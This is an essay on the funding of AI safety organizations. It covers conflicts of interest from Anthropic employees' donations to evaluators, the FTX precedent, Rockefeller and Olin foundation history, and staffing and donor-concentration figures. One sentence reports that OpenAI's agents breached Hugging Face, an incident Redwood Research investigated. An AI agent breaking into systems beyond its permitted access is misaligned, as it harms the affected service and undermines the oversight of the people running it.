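Anthropic's money poses a problem that Facebook's did not, because many AI safety groups exist partly to test, rate or criticize companies like Anthropic. In February 2026 the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. The new version recommends that independent bodies review the big developers' safety claims and requires that reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, said that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do these reviews.

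An evaluator whose budget comes largely from Anthropic's staff might soften a conclusion or choose to investigate something else, even if no donor threatens it. Donors also choose which groups to fund. One commenter on the EA Forum predicted that people in the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favor groups that suit their interests. Transformer likewise wrote that PauseAI US and MIRI, which want to halt or sharply restrict AI development, were unlikely to get much of the money, while groups that test models or do alignment research could expect a lot.

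Generous motives don't remove the conflict of interest. At $120 a share, a damaging report that took 1% off Anthropic's price would cut the value of the three channels by about $3.6 billion. So even an employee who has pledged every share to charity has a reason, possibly an altruistic one, to hope the report is wrong. Selling the donated shares promptly would remove this particular incentive.

The ratings group SaferAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to detect bias. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* identifies Tallinn as SaferAI's main funder and notes that an Anthropic researcher sits on the group's advisory board. SaferAI scores twelve companies on 65 criteria and consistently ranks Anthropic first. But it has also repeatedly lowered Anthropic's score, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5.

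Both facts are consistent with either honest or biased ratings. Anthropic may be the most careful of the twelve, and a biased rater could lower its score while keeping it in first place. A better test would be to have people who receive no money from Anthropic's investors or staff score the same companies on the same criteria. If they also put Anthropic first by a similar margin, SaferAI's funding would matter much less.

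Nonprofits have adopted very different rules about this money, by Transformer's account:

- METR, which tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. It says it is usually stricter than this in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality.
- Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, accepts money from the large AI companies.
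- The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI have no published conflict-of-interest policy on gifts from the companies' employees.
- The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, takes no contributions from companies that develop the most advanced AI, and currently none from their employees either.

METR's written rule would let it accept a gift from an Anthropic engineer it had never worked with, while Tarbell's would not. Epoch's openness is easier to defend than it may sound, because compiling public data on computing power offers less opportunity to flatter a donor than deciding whether a model is safe to release.

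Indirect gifts are harder to police. An employee's stock may pass through a donor-advised fund and then a pooled fund at Longview or Coefficient Giving before it pays an evaluator's salaries, so the evaluator may not know where the money came from. A rule against gifts from employees will do little unless it also covers intermediaries. Asking each intermediary what share of its money came from AI companies' staff would help.

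Refusing the money doesn't make an evaluator fully independent either. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* praises METR for finding donors, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, outside the usual network, but points out that METR can test unreleased models only because the companies allow it to. METR might lose that access if it published a harsh report.

There is also a serious case for accepting gifts. Although Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, warned Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable is inherently risky, he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic's staff spending their money on improving their own industry, because they know it better than any other subject. For example, they can recognize a good safety test more easily than a good malaria program.

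Thousands of donors also have less power over a grantee than one company would. If 200 employees each give an evaluator $10,000, no single donor can punish it by withdrawing, although a report that angered all of them could still cost it $2 million. An evaluator that refuses the money has to find other funding, which for most of the movement's history has meant asking Open Philanthropy or Tallinn, and both now have their own ties to Anthropic.

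A cap seems more practical than a ban for groups that don't judge individual companies. METR's approach looks better for groups that do, because their work has little value if outsiders don't trust it.

### How this compares with FTX

The situation resembles the one before FTX collapsed in 2022, which is a reason for caution. A young company in a fashionable industry has again made its owners very rich, many of them sympathize with effective altruism, and nonprofits are planning for money that hasn't arrived.

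Prosecutors proved that Bankman-Fried had taken his customers' deposits, whereas Anthropic earns its money by selling a product. Its revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent over those six months and had $131 billion on hand before the listing, which added about $117 billion.

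Anthropic is still not financially secure. It has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and about $71 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. Its cash would cover more than three years of payments at that rate, but only a little over a quarter of the total. The rest has to come from future sales or new investors.

Grantees could also check much less about FTX than they can about Anthropic, which must publish its results every quarter and whose share price anyone can look up. A nonprofit might still miss a coming crash, as professional investors often do, but it would have far more warning that its donors were getting poorer.

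The risk of clawback is much lower than it was with FTX. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity program and has written about the expected windfall, told Transformer that donations of legitimately earned shares would be safe from clawback even if the whole AI industry collapsed. An employee's shares belong to the employee, so if Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors would have no claim to shares she had donated. Gifts from the company itself are closer to FTX's grants, but a bankruptcy estate would struggle to reclaim gifts that Anthropic made while it held so much cash.

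The two fortunes are more alike in their dependence on one asset. Bankman-Fried's wealth was tied to FTX, and all the money in Anthropic's three channels is in Anthropic shares. The shares trade on a large public market, so they are far easier to sell than FTX's token was. But the three channels hold about three times as many shares as the company sold in its record offering, so donors would have to sell gradually, and many might want to sell when the lockups end.

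The Future Fund paid quickly, but Anthropic's donors mostly can't give before spring 2027, a difference that could mislead grantees. Still, the expected money is already affecting decisions. Kaufman reasoned that if rich new donors would soon support the charities he cared about, his own money would do more good before they arrived. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for that kind of work.

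These decisions make sense if the money comes. If it doesn't, a donor like Kaufman who gives early loses little, because the charity has his gift either way. But an organization that doubles its staff in 2026, expecting donations from Anthropic's employees to cover the salaries in 2028, could run short of money, as Lightcone did with its hotel half renovated.

The Future Fund's promises and those of Anthropic's founders were both weak. The Future Fund broke many of its commitments because it had no money. Anthropic's founders could withdraw their pledges and still be among the richest people in the world. They could also keep their pledges while giving all the money to causes other than AI safety.

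One improvement over FTX is the number of people involved. FTX's giving depended on four donors and a small staff, while more than 2,000 people have joined Anthropic's program, and they won't all change their minds at once. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder, and he expected midsize donors to be especially important. But a collapse in Anthropic's share price would hurt all of its employees who donate, so a nonprofit with fifty of them as donors should count them as one when it works out how long its savings would last.

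## Two earlier fields built on foundation money: molecular biology and law and economics

Other fields depended on a few private fortunes before AI safety did. In *The Management of Science* (1976), the historian Robert Kohler writes that foundations such as Rockefeller and Carnegie were the most important patrons of American academic science before the Second World War. Government and industry spent more, but on research they designed and carried out themselves. Foundations heavily supported two fields that have since outlived that support: molecular biology, which explains life through molecules such as DNA and proteins, and law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to study legal rules.

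### Warren Weaver's program

In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation put Warren Weaver, a mathematician from the University of Wisconsin, in charge of its natural sciences division. The division had roughly $2 million a year, far too little to support all of science. Weaver decided to concentrate on biology, and especially on using the tools of physics and chemistry to study living things.

Biologists had been discussing this idea for years, but now a foundation officer would choose the projects. In the 1920s, the Rockefeller boards were afraid of seeming to dictate to researchers, so they had mostly given universities money for buildings and endowments and let committees of scientists award the fellowships. But universities grew so fast that one foundation could no longer influence them much in this way, and after a reorganization in 1928 the Rockefeller Foundation began to concentrate on research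 in chosen fields.

Weaver preferred project grants, which averaged about $6,700 a year and usually lasted three years. Many paid physicists or chemists to work with biologists. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects. One was biological research with heavy water at Columbia University. Another helped the Swedish chemist The Svedberg develop the ultracentrifuge, a machine that spins samples fast enough to separate proteins. Rockefeller money later paid for several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States.

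Weaver's own history of the program, in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report, 1958* (1958), puts total spending from 1932 through 1958 at $88.3 million. About $48.9 million went to experimental biology and most of the rest to agriculture. The table shows the full breakdown.

| Use | Share | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Research at universities and other laboratories | 62.5% | 55.2 |
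| The foundation's own field work on crops and viruses | 16.4% | 14.5 |
| Fellowships and training | 13.5% | 11.9 |
| Endowments | 4.0% | 3.5 |
| Buildings | 3.6% | 3.2 |

About 1,400 people held its fellowships or scholarships, and most of them trained outside their own countries.

Weaver could spend so little on buildings and endowments partly because others had already paid for them. The Rockefeller boards had spent nearly $44 million on the natural sciences before 1932, including $2 million for a biology building at Harvard and almost $3 million toward laboratories at Cambridge. His grantees generally had a university post and somewhere to work, but they needed equipment, assistants and an incentive to try something new.

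Biophysics had no such base, and in 1938 Weaver wrote that able young physicists hesitated to enter it because they saw little chance of a permanent job. Building the field would have required endowing professorships, equipping laboratories and recruiting students, which the foundation wasn't willing to do. Weaver put more money into biochemistry and genetics, which already had departments.

The program also survived a drop in the foundation's income. The yield on the foundation's investments fell from 6.59% of their book value in 1929 to 4.21% in 1933, just as the cost of winding up its older programs was nearing its peak. The trustees ended the small earth science program, trimmed fellowships in unrelated fields and abolished grants that universities could spend as they liked. Kohler thinks the cuts gave Weaver more control, because most of what remained was work he had chosen.

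### How the foundation withdrew

After the war the US government began paying for biology on a scale no foundation could match. *Quality of life returns from basic research* describes a coalition of medical researchers, members of Congress and campaigners, in which two wealthy women, Mary Lasker and Florence Mahoney, raised the subject's public profile. Government funding grew extremely fast in the 1950s, and researchers kept a good deal of control over how it was spent because they reviewed each other's proposals.

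The foundation started cutting its support for American biology projects around 1951. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Weaver designed the withdrawal and urged the foundation to move into agriculture. He gave about half a dozen groups large "definitive final grants". More scientists received grants lasting five or seven years, which they could spend on any part of their research. They could draw up to about 50% more than the yearly average in any year, and they kept whatever they didn't spend.

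A laboratory with a seven-year grant of $350,000, or $50,000 a year on average, can draw $75,000 in a year when other grants fall through and almost nothing in a year when they arrive. Weaver wrote that this kind of money was often most useful when nobody spent it. For example, the laboratory's director can promise a young researcher next year's salary before another funder has approved the grant that will eventually cover it.

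These grants suited a field where plenty of new money was arriving, but at awkward times. They would have helped much less in a field with no other funders, because a laboratory would have had to draw the maximum every year and would have used up the grant before the end of the fifth year.

By then the foundation also had less influence over the science. The historian Pnina Abir-Am (2010), in *The Rockefeller Foundation and the Post-WW2 Transnational Ecology of Science Policy*, describes its fall from "solitary splendor" between the wars to a "me too" agenda in the 1950s.

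### Did the foundation steer the science?

People inside the Rockefeller organizations worried about this from the start. Raymond Fosdick, the trustee behind the 1928 reorganization, warned in 1934 that if a foundation announced an interest in a subject, many institutions would "develop a zeal" for it. Simon Flexner, who ran the separate Rockefeller Institute for medical research, suspected that Weaver and his colleagues were "captivated by their own notions" and had imposed them on individual laboratories.

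Kohler's research supports the view that Weaver steered the research he funded. Weaver looked for scientists to fund instead of waiting for applications, and he often discreetly influenced their plans. He passed over the older leaders of American biochemistry in favor of chemists, physicists and physiologists with new methods. Kohler credits this policy with changes of direction in biochemistry, where a new generation learned to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge. But in 1936 Weaver himself told the foundation that a considerable part of the money had only added to the quantity of research, though he claimed a deeper influence on a few groups, including those of Linus Pauling and Niels Bohr.

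The historian Lily Kay argued in *The Molecular Vision of Life* that scientists and their patrons directed biology toward a vision they already had. In her view, molecular biology suited people who hoped to control life, and eventually society, through technology. She wrote that its rise "represented the selection and promotion of a particular kind of science".

Weaver's reports partly support her. In 1934 he asked the trustees whether genetics might one day let people "breed, in the future, superior men", and whether science could "rationalize human behavior". But he was appealing to anxious trustees during the Depression, some of whom wanted to spend the money on immediate social problems. His appeal is better evidence of what they wanted to hear than of what the laboratories were trying to do. Within a few years his division had dropped research on hormones and sex and was concentrating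 on proteins, genes and cells.

Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who had taught at Caltech, quoted Kay's words in Caltech's *Letters* in 1993 and rejected them. He argued that molecular biology developed when it did because X-ray diffraction, isotopes, electron microscopes and other tools had made it possible. He thought that scientists followed the evidence and that foundations' social agendas had very little to do with it. Sinsheimer knew the science firsthand, but he joined the Caltech faculty only in 1957, after the foundation had begun to withdraw. The timing of new tools also doesn't explain who got to use them first, and some early users had Rockefeller grants.

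Abir-Am doubted the foundation's importance for a different reason. She accepted that it had sped up the use of physical methods in biology, but denied that this had done much to create the discipline that emerged in the 1960s, long after the first grants and under very different political conditions. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) recounts the debate she began in 1982, in which four other historians published replies.

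García Deister also warns about hindsight. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod proposed an explanation of how bacteria switch genes on and off. A historian who treats their explanation as the answer to a question the foundation posed in the 1930s will naturally conclude that the foundation's plan worked.

Scholars disagree partly because they are asking about different results. The foundation very probably changed the methods biologists used, since Kohler traces particular tools to particular grants. The case that it created a discipline is weaker, because creating one also took jobs, students and much more money, and by the 1960s government was supplying a great deal of all three.

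### Olin's money in the law schools

Law and economics studies how legal rules affect what people do. For example, if a railway must pay for crop fires started by its sparks, will it fit better equipment? Would it be cheaper for farmers to plant their crops further from the track? The businessman John M. Olin and his colleague William Simon hoped that judges and legislators who thought this way would do less damage to the economy.

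Olin's foundation made its first grant in law and economics in 1974, giving $100,000 to a center that Henry Manne ran at the University of Miami, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*. The center helped people with graduate degrees in economics train as lawyers and taught economics to judges. A typical course for judges included 21 hours of lectures and about 500 pages of reading. By 2015, about 4,000 sitting judges had taken part in such seminars, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Law and Economics to Campus*.

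Manne's center later moved to Emory University and then to George Mason University, but Olin put most of its money into law schools. About $50 million supported scholarship inside them, and about $20 million paid for individual research and special programs. These figures are rounded, since the total usually cited is a little over $68 million. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System* gives that total for 1977 to 2002, so the total may leave out some large final gifts. The Roundtable is an association of donors that admires Olin's work, so it is more reliable on the sums than on their effects.

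The foundation preferred the most prestigious schools, including Chicago, Harvard, Yale, Stanford and Columbia. James Piereson, its executive director, called this a "beachhead strategy". A small program at an elite school would train many future professors and judges, and he expected less famous schools to copy it. Like Open Philanthropy's center at Georgetown, these programs also benefited from their host university's reputation.

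### The planned closure

Olin didn't want his foundation to outlive the people who shared his views, so it set out to spend all its money and closed in 2005. Because the closure was planned, the law schools had time to prepare. The foundation made several large gifts near the end, including $10 million to Harvard in 2003. Harvard Law School (2003) said that it and the foundation expected other donors to match the grant, partly so that the Olin Center there could continue.

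A final gift can support a program indefinitely if the school invests it. At a spending rate of 4.5% a year, $10 million provides $450,000 every year, and a full match doubles that. If the school instead spent the $10 million over five years, it would have $2 million a year until the money ran out.

Stanford's law and economics program received a final $3 million, which the law school's dean said would help secure its future. Stanford Law School's *Law and Economics Program Receives $3 Million Gift* reports that former students of the program were by then teaching at Columbia, Cornell, Harvard and several other universities. The program, which began in 1987, outlasted its patron. Stanford Law School's *John M. Olin Program in Law and Economics* describes seminars, working papers and student fellowships, all still under Olin's name.

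The field did not keep Olin's politics, however. Political scientist Steven Teles's history, *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), credits the Olin programs with helping to establish law and economics at elite schools, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. But as the subject became respectable, it came to resemble the rest of academic economics. Moderate liberals, rather than the free-market thinkers Olin had favored, increasingly dominated it, and it became so mathematical that outsiders found it less useful.

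This seems to be partly a result of permanence. A professor with tenure doesn't need to please the foundation that paid for her center, and after 2005 the Olin Foundation no longer existed. Olin's officers might reasonably have been less satisfied with this outcome, but by Frickel and Gross's standard the movement had succeeded, because it had secure jobs and a great deal of independence from its patron.

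Teles was also careful about how much he attributed to the money. Olin worked with the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers, and paid for one- or two-year law school posts for conservatives and moderates who wanted to become professors. Cady (2010) quotes Teles's judgment that it was "still too early to tell" whether these fellowships had worked. Law schools had become more willing to hire conservatives, so some of the fellows might have found jobs anyway.

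### Three comparisons with AI safety

Universities employed most of Weaver's grantees, and Olin endowed centers at schools that already paid their professors, so neither foundation had to employ the researchers it supported. AI safety has some university centers, but its donors have also built many independent nonprofits, which have no tuition income and usually no endowment.

Both fields had other possible sources of money. Several government agencies were already funding American biology when Rockefeller left it. Law schools could support Olin's programs from their own income and from alumni, and other foundations were interested too. In 2008 the Kauffman Foundation announced an initial $10 million for research on law and economic growth. Fortune's *Law and economics 2.0* (2008) reports that $2.8 million of this was for eight law schools, including Harvard, Yale, Stanford and Columbia,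 and another $2.2 million for young assistant professors.

AI safety also has possible successors to its current patrons, including governments, AI companies and those companies' newly rich employees. These successors are unlikely to fund all of the same work, least of all campaigns against AI companies. Molecular biologists had an easier transition because their new patron wasn't also the subject of their research.

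Olin's grantees could prepare for its closure because the foundation had always planned to close, and some of Weaver's final grants to laboratories ran for five or seven years. FTX went from the first damaging news report to bankruptcy in nine days. Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024 falls in between, since it came with some private warning but no public timetable. Open Philanthropy's "exit grant" to Lightcone in 2023 was closer to Weaver's practice, though much smaller and shorter. Moskovitz and Tuna intend to spend their fortune in their lifetimes, but that timeline is too vague for grantees to budget around.

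It is hard to say how much the planning helped, because molecular biology and law and economics both had other funders. Planning gives a group time to look for money, but a nonprofit that gets two years' notice and finds no other donor will still close.

### Remembering the successes

Both fields are famous because they succeeded, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens when a foundation backs a new subject. Weaver saw a related problem with his own record and called each research grant "an experiment without a control", since nobody could know what would have happened without the grant.

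*A report on scientific branch creation* notes that scientists who moved into molecular biology in the mid-1940s still considered it a gamble, more than ten years after Weaver's program began. About as much time has passed since Open Philanthropy's first AI grant in 2015.

One of the Rockefeller Foundation's less famous programs lasted only a few years. In the mid-1920s Edwin Embree, a foundation officer, started a program in "human biology" that covered human genetics, race, physical anthropology and the brain. It made a large grant to the biologist Raymond Pearl, partly to study people of mixed race. The program did not survive the 1928 reorganization. By Kohler's account, it concentrated on the more controversial fringes of the subject, and Fosdick disliked programs organized around a single problem. The foundation soon marked the program's remaining commitments for termination, with no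 agreement about what should replace them.

Scientists went on studying human genetics and the brain after Embree's program ended. His program and Weaver's had the same wealthy patron, but only Weaver's lasted long enough for other funders to take over.

Between 1932 and 1940 Weaver also made modest grants in meteorology, which was weak in the United States and had obvious military uses. He later called them "a much less successful venture" because he had never persuaded the trustees to make the subject a regular program. His grants in applied mathematics, another weak field with military uses, ran for several years at Brown and New York University, and he thought they had probably helped the country when war came.

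## What the money bought, and how concentrated it still is

Unlike the Rockefeller Foundation, AI safety's donors have had to pay for many researchers' salaries and offices. They have been fairly successful at creating jobs and organizations. The movement also has far more prestige than it did in 2015, but most of the increase probably came from the success of AI itself.

### Jobs

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, with 604 in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other work. The same author's 2022 count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, found about 400.

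The field probably didn't grow quite as fast as those totals suggest, because the later count includes older organizations that the first one missed. The later count's fitted growth rates are 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for everyone else. At those rates, the field had about 570 people in 2022 and roughly doubled by 2025. But the model assumes that every organization has always had its present staff, so it overstates past numbers and understates growth. It estimates about 50 technical researchers in 2015, while one reader who was there remembered at most 30.

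The next table sorts organizations by type of employer, using the list from an earlier version of the count. The sorting is approximate because a few organizations could fit in more than one row.

| Employer | Technical | Other | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and independent researchers | 269 | 316 | 585 | 53% |
| Universities | 131 | 53 | 184 | 17% |
| Companies | 163 | 20 | 183 | 17% |
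| Governments | 51 | 100 | 151 | 14% |
| Total | 614 | 489 | 1,103 | |

The list has two entries for Apart Research, with 10 and 40 staff. The table uses only the larger one, so the nonprofit total could be 30 too high.

Nonprofits employ more than half of these people, which is very different from molecular biology in the 1930s. The largest employer is the UK government's AI Security Institute, with about 75. Four big AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta) together employ only about 110, and most of the other company jobs are at startups.

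The company figure is probably much too low. Readers of the analysis were surprised by its numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people rather than 30. The count covers only full-time safety teams, so it leaves out engineers who spend part of the year on safety.

University researchers are also hard to count because many work on safety without using the label. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18 instead of 10. Other counts were too high. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on advanced AI. One reader noticed that the author always revised the numbers upward, and estimated that the technical count was still 50% to 100% too low.

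The size of the donations also suggests that the table undercounts nonprofit staff. Donors gave about $566 million in 2025, nearly $1 million for each nonprofit employee in the table, and few of these jobs cost that much a year. Some of the money was for later years, and some paid for computing, university research and student training, but uncounted staff probably explain part of the gap.

Donors have found it easier to train people than to create permanent jobs for them. AI safety research fellowships will produce an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of full-time workers counted in the field a year earlier. Some graduates will go to companies or back to university, but nonprofits would have to grow a great deal to hire even half of them.

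Short grants help some of the newcomers. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Most were small, averaging about $3,000, but 95 people got an average of almost $60,000 to change careers. In September, Coefficient Giving handed its career-transition program to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it. Applicants now deal with BlueDot, but much of the money still comes from Coefficient Giving.

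### Prestige

Open Philanthropy funded AI safety for years, but for much of that time grants did little to win over computer scientists. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics considered work on alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their attitude to people's distrust of religious recruiters.

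The university centers did better because Berkeley, Georgetown and Stuart Russell had prestige before they received any grants. But a famous university's name doesn't automatically help an independent nonprofit nearby.

Publishing could have helped more if researchers had cared more about it. Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual machine learning conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in this field.

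Many researchers post their work on LessWrong or as preprints so that colleagues can read it immediately. But outsiders have less reason to trust this work, and the researchers can miss existing work. Researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle language, have complained that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing their methods. Transformer argues that the movement gave up the legitimacy that scientists get from peer review and credentials.

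Academic interest did eventually surge. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counted these papers with a search that includes each one only once:

| Year | AI safety papers |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 |
| 2022 | 427 |
| 2023 | 890 |
| 2024 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 3,813 |

The number more than doubled in 2023 and again in 2024, while the three largest funders' giving barely changed. ChatGPT seems a better explanation for the growth than a delayed effect of earlier grants. It convinced many academics that powerful AI might arrive soon and gave them systems to study. Some authors may also have started using the word "safety" for work they would have done anyway.

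Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, is the best example of safety research gaining prestige from commercial success. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and their colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, as safety research. Companies later used the method to make chatbots helpful, and the number of papers on it and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Open Philanthropy made its OpenAI grant only a few months before the 2017 paper, so it deserves little credit for that work.

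Donors deserve credit for giving newcomers a way into the field. The training program MATS received about 20 times as many applications as it had three years earlier, according to Transformer. If nobody had paid for MATS before ChatGPT, many of these applicants would have had no obvious place to start.

A nonprofit can also earn standing by doing work that companies need an outsider to do. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research investigated a breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents while relying on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The grant paid for the staff whose expertise made Redwood worth asking to investigate.

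### Organizations

Donors have helped create many organizations. The table below merges the two lists in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, counting each organization once, and adds two closures from the *Genealogy*.

| Period | New organizations | Known closures |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | 10 | – |
| 2016 to 2019 | 18 | – |
| 2020 | 5 | – |
| 2021 | 11 | – |
| 2022 | 16 | FTX Future Fund |
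| 2023 | 16 | – |
| 2024 | 25 | Future of Humanity Institute, a New York University research group, OpenAI's Superalignment team, MIRI's technical program |
| 2025, to September | 7 | – |

The *Genealogy* also found that 2024 was the record year, with 24 organizations founded. This isn't independent confirmation, because the paper took its new organizations from the same analysis.

Of the 25 new organizations in 2024, 16 were nonprofits, five were companies, three were government bodies and one was a university research group. Thirteen of the nonprofits had five or fewer staff in 2025. Small groups cost little, which helps explain how so many could start in a year when donors gave no more than before. They are also vulnerable if one grant falls through.

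Only the Future Fund closed because its donor went bankrupt. Superalignment was a team at OpenAI, which announced it in July 2023, promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years, and disbanded it ten months later, after both its leaders had left. Company support can therefore disappear almost as quickly as FTX's did.

The list of closures is certainly too short. The author searched for AI safety organizations in 2025, and a project that had run out of money two years earlier would have been much harder to find. The real failure rate is unknown, so we can't judge from the table how well donors choose.

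In August 2023 four people with budgets from Manifund, a regranting platform, gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* tells this story to raise money, and leaves out the projects that went nowhere. Still, the example suggests that small donors can start a group the largest donor hasn't noticed, even if only the largest can pay for it once it grows.

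Coefficient Giving now also looks for founders directly. Its *Project Tailwind*, which began in September 2026, invites people to start ambitious AI safety projects. Funding starts at $200,000 and can exceed $200 million for projects ready to expand.

The Long-Term Future Fund, for years the main alternative for individuals and small groups, closed in August 2026. It had given about $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but $1.2 million in 2025. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, started with a seed grant of about $900,000.

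### Calculating concentration

The largest donor's share is the simplest measure of concentration, but it doesn't show how the rest of the money is divided. Economists often square each payer's percentage share and add up the squares. One donor who gives everything scores 10,000, and ten equal donors score 1,000. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

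The table applies this to the funders in the November 2026 edition of the *Bulletin*. Dollar amounts are in millions.

| Funder | 2025 | Share squared | 2026, expected | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 5,218 | 1,000 | 2,916 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 250 | 182 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 112 | 200 | 117 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 28 | 100 | 29 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | 100 | 29 |
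| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 38 | 64 | 12 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0 | 45 | 6 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 7 | 40 | 5 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 3 | 20 | 1 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 1 | 33 | 1 |
| Total | 566 | about 5,400 | 1,852 | about 3,300 |

In 2025 Coefficient Giving supplied $409 million of the $566 million in funding, or 72.2%. Adding up the squares of all donors' percentage shares gives a concentration score of about 5,400. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 5,200 of those points, and all the other donors together account for about 190. Funding was therefore more concentrated than if two donors had each given half, which would score 5,000.

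Coefficient Giving is expected to provide 54% of the funding in 2026, and the overall concentration score would be about the same as if three donors gave equal amounts. Funding would still be highly concentrated, but much less so than in 2025. Coefficient Giving's share would fall even though its giving would more than double, because other donors plan to increase theirs faster.

Without the money from companies and the US National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy's share in 2024 was also 72%. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* found 57% for that year because it included about $23 million from those sources. Open Philanthropy's dominance among philanthropists therefore doesn't seem to have changed much between the two years.

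### How solid the figures are

Several of the grantmakers in the table share donors. SFF appears to have almost doubled its giving in 2026, with nearly all of the growth coming from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune already supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. He gave $29.0 million through SFF's main round, and Jaan Tallinn gave $34.1 million, about as much as in 2025. Both men also fund Lightcone Commons, which no longer publishes how much each funder is giving. BlueDot's grants, included under the smaller funders, also come partly from Coefficient Giving.

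Coefficient Giving's $409 million for 2025 comes from two of its funds. One of them, with $85 million, covers other global catastrophes besides AI. But its public grant lists are incomplete, though it has kept adding back-dated grants. The commenter on *Historical EA funding data* suggested that the lists might omit as much as half of its spending. If they still do, its true share would be 84%.

Longview Philanthropy's number is also uncertain. Longview wrote that it had directed over $50 million in 2025, while later statements give more than $60 million, and more than $75 million for all its causes. Coefficient Giving's share stays between 70% and 74% whichever figure is right.

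The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million matters much more. The *Bulletin* extrapolates that figure from the foundation's statement in June that it was finalizing over $130 million in grants for AI resilience. By November the foundation had not published a list of recipients, and resilience also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

This table shows how much some of these choices change the result.

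| Calculation | Largest share | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, as listed | 72% | 5,400 |
| 2025, using only Coefficient Giving's main AI fund | 67% | 4,800 |
| 2026, as listed | 54% | 3,300 |
| 2026, adding Moskovitz's SFF money to Coefficient Giving and removing BlueDot | 56% | 3,500 |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 4,200 |

Every version is far above 1,800, so these errors don't change the basic conclusion. The improvement from 2025 to 2026 is less certain. Almost half of it depends on the OpenAI Foundation, which has a large financial interest in one of the companies the movement wants to make safer.

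The *Bulletin* leaves some funders out of its table, but most of the omitted private funders are small. Adding the Future of Life Institute's $7 million in grants for 2025 would lower Coefficient Giving's share by less than one percentage point. Astralis has no figure for 2025, although it distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months.

Grant evaluation is about as concentrated as the money. The *Bulletin* estimates that the listed funders have 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, 75 of whom (54%) work for Coefficient Giving. These figures exclude the part-time evaluators at SFF and Lightcone Commons.

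The sum of squares also does not measure the donors' shared exposure to AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are "pretty leveraged into AI".

Astralis is probably the most useful newcomer for making the field less dependent on a few donors. It pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries, none of them dominant, and refuses gifts from the big AI companies and their employees. Jan Beckers, a German investor, has also committed €50 million over three to seven years through his own foundation. That is at most about €17 million a year, but it comes from outside the field's usual group of donors.

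### Has government overtaken philanthropy?

The *Genealogy* describes a much less concentrated field, in which government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up programs. That would be a major change, because government funding doesn't depend on one person's fortune.

The project recorded 79 grants and programs worth $764 million. Philanthropy provided $415 million, governments $339 million and a company-backed fund $9 million. Philanthropy is still ahead over the whole period, but the claim is about the years since 2023, when nearly all the government money appeared.

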